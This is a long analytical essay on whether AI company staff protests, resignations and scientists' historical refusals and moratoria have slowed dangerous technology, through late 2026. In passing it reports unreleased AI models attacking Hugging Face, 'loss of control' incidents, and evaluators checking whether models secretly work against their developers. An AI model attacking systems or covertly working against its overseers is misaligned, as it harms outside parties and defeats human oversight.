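When the exceptional researcher leaves, the company loses 27 times as much as when the average one does. Companies seem to believe such people exist, since they offer some of them hundreds of millions of dollars. If 200 researchers leave together, they have more effect than 200 who leave separately, because their employers have to compete for the same few replacements.

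The last row assumes that safety staff are as replaceable as capability staff, and that losing 1 percent of them reduces the good they do together by 0.3 percent. On those figures, the harm from one safety researcher's departure is ten times the good from an average capability researcher's departure. To offset that harm, she would have to raise the chance of a one-year pause by about one in 2,200. The harm is smaller if she continues her research elsewhere, as Benton and Engels do at METR. If critics are right that her work mainly helped to sell the product, her departure may do no harm.

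All these figures depend on the assumptions that the industry acts as a single developer and that people who leave don't join a rival. If only one company loses its staff, the others may overtake it.

### Google gave up Project Maven, then returned to military work

Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage, is the best-known success for staff pressure. In the spring of 2018, several thousand Google employees signed a letter asking their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to pull out, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract, and it soon published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. It also dropped Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, after journalists exposed the project and staff protested. Jack Poulson, a senior scientist, quit over Dragonfly because of what he called a "forfeiture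 of our values" (Abdalla, 2025, *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide*).

Palantir and other contractors continued Maven without Google, so the staff changed what Google built but probably not what the Pentagon got. Google then returned to military work in stages. In December 2022 it won a share of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. In February 2025 it dropped the ban on weapons from its principles, not quite seven years after adopting it, and in April 2026 it reached a classified agreement with the Pentagon.

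Google was much less accommodating over Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with Israel. On 16 April 2024 workers held sit-ins at its offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California. Google fired about 28 people that week and more soon afterwards. The campaign group No Tech for Apartheid counts about 50 dismissals, according to HR NEWS, but Google had not confirmed that figure. Google said everyone it dismissed had taken part in disrupting its buildings, while some of the workers said many of those dismissed had never entered the offices. They complained to the National Labor Relations Board, but nobody has publicly reported an outcome.

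Google also had less freedom to give way on Nimbus than on Maven. It could let the Maven contract expire, but one of its lawyers had warned before the Nimbus bid of "a non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government". According to an investigation that HR NEWS cites, the Nimbus contract prevents Google and Amazon from restricting how Israel uses their products. Staff who want to stop such a project have the best chance before their company signs the contract.

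The Nimbus sit-ins led Liguori to become an activist at work, an effect that would not have shown up in the contract. She first heard of Nimbus when Google fired the American protesters. Not knowing what else to do, she bought a Palestine hoodie and wore it to the office. Later she joined a union drive at DeepMind, and in February 2026 she helped organise a demonstration outside its London office.

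### OpenAI changes its exit agreements

In May 2024, former OpenAI staff won a narrower demand. The company had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it, and could take back equity they had already earned if they refused. Kokotajlo had declined to sign. When Vox published the terms, Sam Altman said he hadn't known about the threat to people's equity and was embarrassed by it. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reports that OpenAI removed the clauses that month.

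The same article says that Altman reaffirmed a pledge to spend at least 20 percent of OpenAI's computing power on safety, after Leike had accused the company of breaking it. This promise is much harder to check than one about exit contracts. A departing employee can read her contract and show it to a lawyer or a journalist, but outsiders can't see how OpenAI divides its computing power, and the company can decide what to call safety. Staff probably have more success with demands that are easy to check, because everyone would soon know if the company broke its word.

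### The July petition

"Pacing the Frontier", the petition of July 2026, asked for the means to slow AI development, which was more difficult. The companies have since contributed a little towards this. In the autumn OpenAI published data on the perplexity of its models over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Mowshowitz says OpenAI suggested using it to track progress and help pace development. Companies would need some measure like this before they could agree to slow down, because they would have to know how fast each of them was progressing.

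Wright (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*, reports that technology executives widely supported Amodei's September essay on pacing, while President Trump called the talk of a slowdown a "HOAX". OpenAI and Anthropic kept training more powerful models. The petition's more than 1,000 signatures may have made it easier for executives to speak up, but the Hugging Face attack happened in the same month and would have alarmed them even without the petition.

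### How far OpenAI kept its promise on evaluators

In September Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for a first phase. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the terms of these agreements.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
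|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | One training run, though METR had proposed a broad survey |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and it can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
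| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | It reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

The new assessors can see source code, training data and unfinished versions of models where their work requires it. That is much more than OpenAI allowed in the summer, when METR and a Redwood Research employee spent six days in its offices after the Hugging Face attack, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential details from its reports, but it cannot ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable.

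The assessors still see far less than an employee can. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, notes that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what staff say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Under these rules, an employee who wanted to report a broken safety rule might well keep quiet.

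Mowshowitz adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. OpenAI told NPR, the American public radio network, that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, the voluntary safety agreement that technology companies signed with Trump in September. Altman's promise went further than that agreement, and so far OpenAI appears to have kept only part of it.

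### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired the three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, on 1 October, about six weeks before it signed these agreements. According to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, the company's complaint about how they handled information covered work with an outside group that evaluates AI models.

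The researchers give a different account. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face inquiry. He says the company told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models easy to monitor, and the three say he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* quotes him as saying he believes they lost their jobs "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation."

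OpenAI replied on 9 October in a statement reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said its investigation had found a breach of trust that went beyond anything in the researchers' letter, but it gave no details of the breach. It also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* summarises a *Wall Street Journal* account of the firings. According to that account, OpenAI began looking for a leak after a September article described a design that makes a model's reasoning harder for people to see. Its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their phones and show their Signal chats. The company suspected them of passing details to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, partly through disappearing messages.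 The three deny breaking any rules.

Nobody outside can settle this without seeing the messages or the investigators' findings. The three probably didn't lose their jobs over their public opinions alone, since they had all criticised the industry openly for weeks. In September Korbak had posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and pleased that he could say so. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI was punishing a real leak or objecting to how freely the three dealt with outsiders.

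Their former colleagues may become more cautious whichever account is true. Assessors depend on employees to tell them where to look. An employee who knows that three people lost their jobs after working with outside groups, but not exactly what they did wrong, has good reason to say as little as possible. The three had asked OpenAI in their letter to keep its September promise on evaluators. All of them regard November's terms as a retreat from that promise, which Korbak called "an awkward overpromise".

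### Disputes over lobbying, release and training

In October, Curi described researchers at OpenAI as unusually influential. Some had openly criticised a political fund, and Greg Brockman then decided not to give it another $25 million. OpenAI also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill on independent audits in California. Anthropic's researchers complicated the company's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

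Someone close to the Trump administration complained to Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI as a leader on policy. This is better evidence of staff influence than the staff's own account would be, because people who press for a change have a reason to believe they caused it, whereas this person disliked the result and had no reason to flatter them. But Curi's sources close to the companies also say that executives were responding to safety incidents and public hostility to AI, and that they had come to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it. Staff may have decided the timing of a change that was coming anyway.

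By November, the dispute was about the models themselves rather than lobbying. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen unnamed sources, who told her that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful models. Some wanted to keep such models for internal use only, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Several feared that executives would put profit before safety.

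OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security, and warned that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased, which supports this warning. Employees who win a ban on release might therefore leave the most dangerous systems running inside the company, where the public would know less about them.

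Robinson's resignation shows another limit to what leaving can achieve. Achiam publicly agreed with Robinson, which is more than most people who resign can hope for, but that did not lead to the hiring of any of the safety experts Robinson had asked for.

### Two studies of protest and abandonment

Mohamed Abdalla, of the University of Alberta, studied how tech workers protest and what they think works. He searched a database of US newspapers for stories about workers at Google and Microsoft. Of the 11,859 articles he found, 154 were relevant, and these described 153 actions between the late 1980s and March 2025. Anonymous leaks to the press and quiet internal protests, such as petitions, each made up 22 percent of the actions, and lawsuits made up 16 percent.

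The reported actions peaked in the late 2010s and became less frequent after 2020. Abdalla suggests that companies may have cracked down, or that newspapers may have lost interest. He also thinks that successes have become rarer, because companies now retaliate more and sign contracts that they can't cancel in response to staff pressure. The Maven and Nimbus cases fit that description. But more than half of the 153 actions were about working conditions, discrimination or sexual harassment, so his record is only a rough guide to protests over what a company builds.

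He then asked current and recent employees who had taken part in such actions to judge 37 kinds of protest. They looked at four kinds at a time and picked those with the most and least impact, then did the same for risk. Five people completed all 74 sets, and a few others completed some.

The raters mostly agreed. Abdalla repeatedly split their answers at random into two halves, and the rankings from each half were very similar (a correlation of 0.92, where 1 would be perfect). The raters tended to rate riskier actions as having more impact. Leaking ranked high, especially when the leaker went public. Legal and official routes, such as suing or reporting the company to a regulator, ranked near the bottom. Organising and other ways of building a community ranked second for general impact but in the middle for quick results. That is discouraging for AI staff, who may lose their leverage as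 models learn to do their jobs.

These are the opinions of a handful of activists, who could be wrong even where they agree. People who have risked their jobs also have a reason to believe that taking such risks works. Abdalla concludes that tech workers need a "radical flank", meaning a more confrontational group whose existence makes the moderates' demands easier to accept, but his data don't test this idea. The actions he lists extend to sabotage and violence, which could just as easily turn colleagues and the public against the moderates.

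In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) asked why organisations abandon AI systems. In a public database of 2,109 controversies over AI and algorithms, they found 91 cases in which an organisation had abandoned a system. Ethical concerns played a part in 81. Feedback from users, employees, campaigners and others mattered in about half, and legal worries in about two fifths. Organisations had put 77 of the 91 systems into use before abandoning them.

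They also surveyed people who build or manage AI systems and got 28 usable answers. These described 12 abandoned projects and 5 that went ahead although the respondent thought they should have been stopped. The reasons looked quite different.

| Reason for stopping | Database cases (of 91) | Survey cases (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Feedback from people affected or involved | 45 | 8 |
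| Law and regulation | 37 | 1 |
| Technical problems in development | 23 | 14 |
| Lack of money, time or expertise | 4 | 9 |
| Priorities and politics inside the organisation | 10 | 9 |

The contrast comes largely from Chappidi and Singh's choice of sources. People add a case to the database because it caused a scandal, so scandals dominate it. The survey reached projects that failed quietly, often before outsiders had heard of them. Its 17 cases are too few to support exact comparisons, but they suggest that ordinary obstacles, such as poor data or high costs, stop many projects that nobody protests against. Frontier companies have more money and expertise than almost anyone, so these obstacles are less likely to stop them.

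Critics can still influence decisions by pointing to cost. When Stanford researchers took down Alpaca, a language model that critics had accused of spreading misinformation, the university's spokesperson mentioned only the expense of running it. An engineer who can't persuade her managers that a system is wrong may be able to show them what a lawsuit or a delayed launch would cost.

Chappidi and Singh also had to exclude many systems that only seemed to have been discontinued. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but continued in Pittsburgh. Malta stopped a video surveillance programme and years later appointed a new board to oversee it. Google's return to military work followed the same pattern on a larger scale.

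### Exit, inside voice and outside pressure

Staff who stay can object repeatedly, and they know which decisions are coming. A person who leaves gets attention only once, and resignations probably have less effect as they become more common. Mowshowitz credits Coxon's resignation with starting the wave of open worry among AI researchers in September. When Robinson resigned a few weeks later, he began his account by admitting that such resignations had become "something of a cliché". Coxon's influence is therefore a poor basis for estimating the effect of the next resignation.

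Coxon's case also shows how hard it is to credit leaving alone with an effect. His post carried far more weight because Hubinger and others who still worked at Anthropic backed it. Wright, describing the same weeks, dates the panic to Hubinger's post and says Amodei's essay on pacing came after it. Hubinger might not have spoken so bluntly without Coxon, and his support made it harder to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled employee of four months.

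Wiblin, speaking for 80,000 Hours, wants much more outside pressure from journalists, campaigners, independent experts and officials, and louder objections from staff. He calls the record of such work "pretty remarkable for the modest amount of effort that has gone into it". He thinks it works because many people at the companies want to do the right thing and the companies fear losing staff. He also argues that AI may soon move too fast for critics to wait for legislation.

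Anthropic's draft federal law is a fair test of his claim, because the company had circulated it privately and gave some ground once outsiders saw it. Fierce criticism online quickly drew a long defence from its head of federal affairs, a concession from Amodei that the company could have handled the matter better, and a promise to rewrite the draft. By Wiblin's reading, the rewrite would let states set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches, but they still couldn't halt a model's training themselves, which was the power critics cared about most.

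Outside pressure also depends on insiders. Vox needed someone to show it OpenAI's exit agreements, and Wiblin needed someone to leak Anthropic's draft. Staff need outsiders as well, because managers find it easier to ignore an internal complaint than one that reporters are asking about. Officials can go further than either group. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, and a company can't ignore an attorney general. But a court may take years to decide, which supports Wiblin's point about speed.

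### What successes alone can't show

People mostly remember the campaigns that worked. Boag and colleagues (2022) illustrated their study of collective action in the tech industry with three successful campaigns. Such cases can show how a campaign succeeds, but not how often campaigns do. If staff won 10 of the 12 serious demands they made, protest would usually work, whereas if they won 10 of 200, it would usually fail, but the list of successes would be the same in both cases.

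Even a real concession may have had another cause, so crediting the staff requires knowing what the company would have done if they had kept quiet. Google might have dropped Dragonfly because of criticism from politicians and human rights groups, and OpenAI says it based its policy on what it sees in its own technology. A promise also shouldn't count as a success until someone has checked that the company kept it, and the answer can depend on when they check, as with Maven, which was a clear victory in 2019 but looks like a delay from 2026.

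Failures can mislead in the same way. Managers who remember the protests over Project Maven may quietly decline a contract or choose not to propose a project because they expect trouble from their staff, and newspapers won't report those decisions.

A better test would list demands when staff make them, before anyone knows the outcome, and check each one after a fixed period. It would include demands that attracted no publicity and, where possible, compare the outcomes with similar decisions at companies whose staff stayed silent. Altman's promise of embedded evaluators is a good place to start, because he made it in public and the terms are on record. OpenAI and Transluce say they intend to run a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models and to information on how test results affect release decisions.

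## What scientists' refusals and moratoria have achieved

Since 1939, scientists have refused or paused work they thought dangerous, and most of those cases are old enough for their results to be known. It is too early to know how the protests at AI companies will turn out.

### Rotblat and Wiener

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the American-led project to build the atomic bomb because he feared that Germany would build one first. In March 1944 he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then America's allies. By the end of the year it was clear that Germany had abandoned its own bomb, so Rotblat asked to leave the laboratory at Los Alamos and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. In *Retrospective*, an obituary in *Science*, Holdren calls him the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds.

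Rotblat's departure had no visible effect on the bomb, which was ready for testing seven months later. He couldn't persuade colleagues to follow him either, because the intelligence chief forbade him to tell anyone why he was going. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls that security agents had compiled a dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. He disproved the accusation but still had to pretend that he was leaving only because he was worried about his wife in Poland, so his withdrawal could not become an open refusal.

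Other scientists at Los Alamos had also joined because of Germany, and they gave Rotblat several reasons for staying. Most often they said they were curious whether their calculations were right and thought debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers.

Rotblat had more influence later, through engagement. He moved into medical physics and helped found the Pugwash Conferences, which from 1957 brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War to discuss arms control. In 1972 Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet group, credited Pugwash proposals with six agreements, including the 1963 treaty against most nuclear tests and the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, according to slides hosted by ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste. But Evangelista,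 Clavarino and colleagues (2019) point out in *Article Review Forum No. 852* that Millionshchikov was trying to persuade his government to keep supporting the group, and that Rotblat himself wrote many of the works on Pugwash's history.

The claim about missile defence is the more convincing. Evangelista and his fellow reviewers say Soviet participants did not at first accept that missile defence could be dangerous. The Americans worked hard to persuade them that each side would be safer if the other could still retaliate. The test ban owes more to public protests against radioactive fallout, which had been going on since an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. In *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats*, the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel (2025) uses both treaties to illustrate his view that politicians are more likely to listen to scientists when the public is engaged.

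Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, publicly refused to give a researcher at an aircraft company a copy of a wartime paper that might help with guided missiles. In his reply, *A Scientist Rebels*, Wiener (1947) explained that he thought such missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately. He admitted that the company could get the paper from the government with enough effort, so he could "only protest pro forma". He also said he didn't expect to publish any future work that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists", which was potentially a much larger sacrifice than withholding one paper.

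Wiener refused to help develop guided missiles, but many other people knew enough mathematics to guide one. In *Pure Science*, a sympathetic column in the socialist paper *Labor Action*, Fenwick (1947) called the refusal honourable but of limited utility. The United States had intercontinental missiles ready for use by 1959.

### The Chicago protests of 1945

Scientists at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory had finished most of their work on the atomic bomb by the spring of 1945 and had time to think about its use. In June, seven of them, led by the physicist James Franck, sent the government a report opposing a surprise attack on Japan. The Franck Report proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before observers from many countries. It predicted that a surprise attack would start an arms race and destroy the trust needed for international control.

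Four senior physicists who advised the government, including Robert Oppenheimer, replied within days that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. Leo Szilard, one of the seven, then petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the detailed terms, and even then to consider his moral responsibilities. Seventy scientists signed the 17 July version of the petition. Groves held it back until the beginning of August, and Truman almost certainly did not see it before the attack on Hiroshima on 6 August.

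The protesters didn't speak for all their colleagues. When the laboratory's director polled 150 Chicago scientists in July, 15 percent wanted to use the bomb in the most militarily effective way. The largest group, 46 percent, chose a "military demonstration in Japan" followed by another chance to surrender. Some of them may have understood this demonstration as an attack on a city. Only 13 percent opposed any military use in that war.

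The protests therefore changed nothing about the bombing. Nobody involved had threatened to stop work, and by July such a threat would have come too late because the first bombs were almost complete. The scientists had more success once they could speak publicly. They lobbied Congress against a bill that would have given the army a large role in atomic energy, and in 1946 Congress put a civilian commission in charge instead.

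### Keeping fission secret

Szilard had tried to withhold knowledge even before the war. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms, and a bomb is possible only if enough neutrons are released. Early in 1939 Szilard asked physicists not to publish their measurements of these neutrons. The plan failed because one laboratory, Frédéric Joliot-Curie's in Paris, refused and published its measurements that spring. Within days German physicists were telling their government that a bomb might be possible.

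A second attempt in 1940 worked better. American journals began sending sensitive papers to a committee, which could delay publication until after the war while preserving the authors' credit for making a discovery first. Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) suggests a similar arrangement as one way to slow AI research.

Historians disagree about how much this secrecy hindered Germany. A reactor needs a moderator to slow neutrons down, and Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard found that very pure graphite would work but kept the result secret. In Germany, Walther Bothe tested graphite that was less pure than he thought and concluded that graphite was unsuitable. The Germans therefore relied on heavy water from a single plant in Norway, which Allied saboteurs and bombers attacked. If Fermi had published the result, Bothe might have found his mistake.

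According to the historian Mark Walker, however, German army officials learned that impurities were to blame but thought purified graphite too expensive. In 1942 they also decided that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and the programme stayed small. If Walker is right, secrecy did little to hinder the German programme. It also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who noticed in 1942 that papers on fission had disappeared from Western journals, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb.

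### The pledge against Star Wars

In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI, or "Star Wars"), a plan to protect the United States from nuclear missiles, partly with weapons in space. Two years later, physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois started a pledge not to seek or accept SDI money. They thought the system would not work and that trying to build it would speed up the arms race. By May 1986 about 6,500 academic scientists and engineers had signed, including more than half the faculty of the country's 20 leading physics departments.

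SDI continued without them. Most of the money went to weapons laboratories and defence companies, and officials said plenty of academics were still applying for the rest. The United States spent roughly $30 billion over ten years and never built the shield. In 1993 the Clinton administration renamed the programme and directed it mainly at shorter-range missiles.

The collapse of the Soviet Union and the failure of the technology explain most of this. SDI's X-ray laser never came close to working as a weapon. In 1987 the American Physical Society reported that scientists would need a decade or more just to find out whether laser and particle-beam weapons were feasible. Its panel had access to classified research, so experts who helped assess the programme may have damaged it more than those who boycotted it. The pledge did make it harder for the government to claim that scientists supported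 the programme, which probably helped critics in Congress to cut the budget. President Trump revived the idea of interceptors in space in 2025, under the name Golden Dome.

### The recombinant DNA pause

The biologist Paul Berg postponed an experiment in 1971. He had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that normally lives in the human gut, and colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped. By 1974 new methods had made such experiments much easier. That July, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking biologists everywhere to put off two kinds of work: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and inserting DNA from animal viruses.

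No one is known to have broken the moratorium. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to let most of the work resume with precautions that matched the risk. Simple experiments needed little more than ordinary good practice. Riskier ones required sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and a few experiments remained off limits. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, made similar rules a condition of its grants. It began to relax them within three years, because the accidents people feared had not happened.

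The scientists' refusal explains nearly all of this pause, since no government had ordered it. But the scientists were asking for very little. Biologists gave up a small part of their work for several months and would probably get it back, and a laboratory that cheated would have had trouble publishing its results or keeping its grants. Asilomar's organisers also left biological weapons off the agenda, and in the same years the Soviet Union secretly began using genetic engineering to develop them. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* cites Soviet biological weapons research as the best example of a government doing in secret what most people consider unethical.

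### Edited babies and mirror bacteria

Changes to an embryo's DNA can pass to every later generation, so scientists call this germline editing. An international summit said in 2015 that it would be irresponsible to make babies this way until the technique was shown to be safe and society broadly agreed to its use. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had done it anyway and that twin girls had been born; a third child was born later. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

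In March 2019, Berg and 17 other scientists and ethicists called for a global moratorium of perhaps five years on heritable gene editing. Governments never agreed to one, but no further births of gene-edited children have come to light. Grace finds it striking that, without any explicit agreement, countries hold back from altering human genes even though it might make them more competitive. National laws explain much of this restraint, since dozens of countries ban the practice. Editing can also damage DNA, and most couples who carry a genetic disease can have embryos screened instead.

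This restraint now faces pressure from investors. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing can be made safe. Its backers include OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The company says it will not go further unless the research shows that editing can be done safely. Predictions that human cloning was inevitable have not come true, though. In *The myth of technological inevitability*, Karpf recalls that *WIRED* magazine routinely told readers between 1997 and 2002 to get used to the idea, and nobody has yet credibly reported a cloned person.

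Mirror bacteria don't exist yet. Many molecules in living things could come in a left-handed or right-handed form, like gloves, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and so might the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check, so it could spread widely and kill people, animals and plants. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned of this in *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, published in *Science* with a technical report of about 300 pages. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up that work.

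"Confronting risks of mirror life" asked scientists not to create mirror bacteria, and funders not to pay for the attempt, unless strong evidence emerged that the bacteria would not be dangerous. It still supported research on mirror molecules, which could make long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Scientists have since discussed the proposal at conferences in Paris and Manchester. Few of them defend making a whole mirror cell, but they disagree about how close to one research should be allowed to get. For example, a mirror ribosome could make mirror proteins cheaply for medicine, but it would also be one of the hardest parts of a mirror cell to build.

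It is too early to call the warning about mirror bacteria a success. The *Science* article estimated that a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away, so the warning can't have stopped anyone who was about to make one. But the warning did come before any company or army depended on the technology. Adamala also had better evidence of good faith than most people who raise alarms, because she wanted to stop her own work.

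### Conditions that recur

Refusal was most effective when few people could do the work, others could see who was doing it, and anyone who broke the agreement gained little. It also helped if experts agreed about the danger and had an alternative to the work. The 1974 pause met all five conditions. The SDI pledge did not meet the first, because defence companies could do most of the work without the universities. The Chicago scientists disagreed among themselves and were not free to tell the public.

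Small groups of experts can have great influence at an early stage. AI Impacts describes a taboo on solar geoengineering research that lasted until the editor of a leading climate journal broke it, after which the number of papers grew more than twentyfold within two years. Official scientific bodies' reluctance to recommend the technology also helped opponents of the small balloon tests in Britain and Sweden.

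AI Impacts finds that social norms are especially strong when they support rules that someone can enforce. A drug company that defied regulators by deliberately infecting volunteers with Covid-19 to test a vaccine might have destroyed itself. Regulators also have an incentive to be cautious, because people blame them for approving something harmful but seldom for blocking something good. These pressures hold a technology back equally well whether or not doing so is wise, so they can also do harm. Grace notes that American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

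Grace infers from such cases that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think. AI Impacts is more cautious, and says the biggest reason to doubt its own cases is that a firm may have had little to gain from a technology that would have greatly benefited society. Earlier Covid-19 vaccines, for example, might have been worth trillions of dollars to society, but Pfizer could not have collected most of that money.

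### What lists of abandoned technologies leave out

Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, has collected about 160 possible cases of technologies that people delayed, restrained or abandoned, and says that many need much more study. AI Impacts has a shorter list and, according to its *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, has investigated only three cases: geoengineering, nuclear power and trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It has not investigated others, including human genetic engineering and the wartime delay in nuclear research.

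Like the best-known staff campaigns, these cases can't show how often restraint succeeds. *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* explains that AI Impacts finds them by brainstorming, asking people and searching related writing for technologies that someone resisted. This method leaves out guided missiles, the hydrogen bomb and other technologies that scientists opposed but failed to stop.

The lists may also leave out successes, because a weapon that never got past the design stage is easy to forget. And restraint may not be the reason a listed technology disappeared. Electric cars sold well in the United States around 1900 and then declined. Some writers say buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine, but the poor batteries of the time could explain the decline without any choice based on values. Similarly, counting SDI as a victory for the boycott would credit the signatories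 with a result that came from the failure of the lasers.

The five conditions come from a few well-known cases, so they are reasonable guesses about what helps and nothing like a tested theory.

### How many conditions does AI meet?

AI meets one condition fairly well, three partly and one hardly at all.

| Condition | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | SDI pledge, 1986 | Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
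|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few actors | Yes | No | Yes | Mostly |
| Visible work | Mostly | Partly, since much was classified | Mostly | Partly |
| Modest gains from defecting | Yes | No, for contractors | Yes | No |
| Agreement among experts | Enough to pause | Strong in university physics | Strong about whole cells | On some points |
| Substitutes | Yes | Yes, other research | Yes, mirror molecules | Partly |

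The few frontier companies all need advanced chips. Their situation is closer to that of the biologists who relied on NIH grants than to that of SDI, which could easily do without the people who refused. The number of frontier companies could grow if others learn to train similar models with fewer chips.

A large data centre is hard to hide, but outsiders can't easily tell what is happening inside. According to AI Impacts, it soon becomes obvious when someone is building a nuclear reactor, whereas a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine. Building fewer reactors meant that engineers learned more slowly how to build them cheaply, but a ban on releasing AI models might slow development much less, because companies can keep improving models without releasing them and use the newest ones in their own research.

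The main difference is how much a developer gains by defecting. A half-finished mirror bacterium earns nothing, while each improvement in AI can be sold to fund the next. A commenter on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argues that this makes AI harder to restrain than nuclear power, since a company can train and release a model within a year and perhaps break even a few years later. Anthropic would give up far more by stopping than Berg's laboratory did. Grace would reply that an AI that kills its makers is worth nothing to them, so a company that understood the danger would have no reason to build it. This is true only if the company is nearly sure of disaster, because one that sees a 10 percent chance of extinction and a 90 percent chance of enormous profit may still be tempted.

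AI researchers agree less than the biologists did about the danger and how soon it might come. Even July's petition asked only for the means to slow down, whereas Berg's letter asked people to stop. A narrower request, such as a pause on letting AI systems train their successors without human supervision, might win wider agreement. Berg and his colleagues likewise asked for a halt only to particular experiments.

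Specialized programs can partly substitute for a general superintelligence. A hospital can use a program that only reads X-rays, and a biologist can use one that only predicts the shapes of proteins. Safety research would also give displaced capability researchers something to do. But a government that wants superintelligence for military advantage won't accept specialized programs like these instead.

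Even if AI met all five conditions, the standard of success might have to be higher. AI Impacts points out that the harm from most technologies grows with how much of them people build, so two nuclear plants are roughly twice as worrying as one. He Jiankui's breach of the consensus on germline editing affected three children, and the consensus survived. If a single AI system could endanger everyone, a consensus on AI would fail if even one laboratory broke it.

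## Does it help to stop while rivals continue?

If a single laboratory can break a consensus on AI, a company may seem to gain nothing by stopping before its rivals agree to stop, because someone else would build the next dangerous model, perhaps with less care. A country that banned AI research while another continued would face the same problem.

Much depends on whether the pause is unilateral, meaning one developer halts whatever the others do, or conditional, meaning it lasts only if others join. In March 2026 the protest group StopTheRace.ai asked companies for a very cautious conditional promise to stop AI research if every other AI company in the world agreed to stop too. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424* that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had informally accepted something like this in principle, and that Anthropic had shown interest but made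 no explicit commitment. Alexander thought the request was reasonable but very unlikely to succeed.

A promise to stop only if every rival also stops commits a developer to almost nothing, because a single refusal releases everyone. Anthropic made a similar pledge in June, which the sceptical Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* calls "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will."

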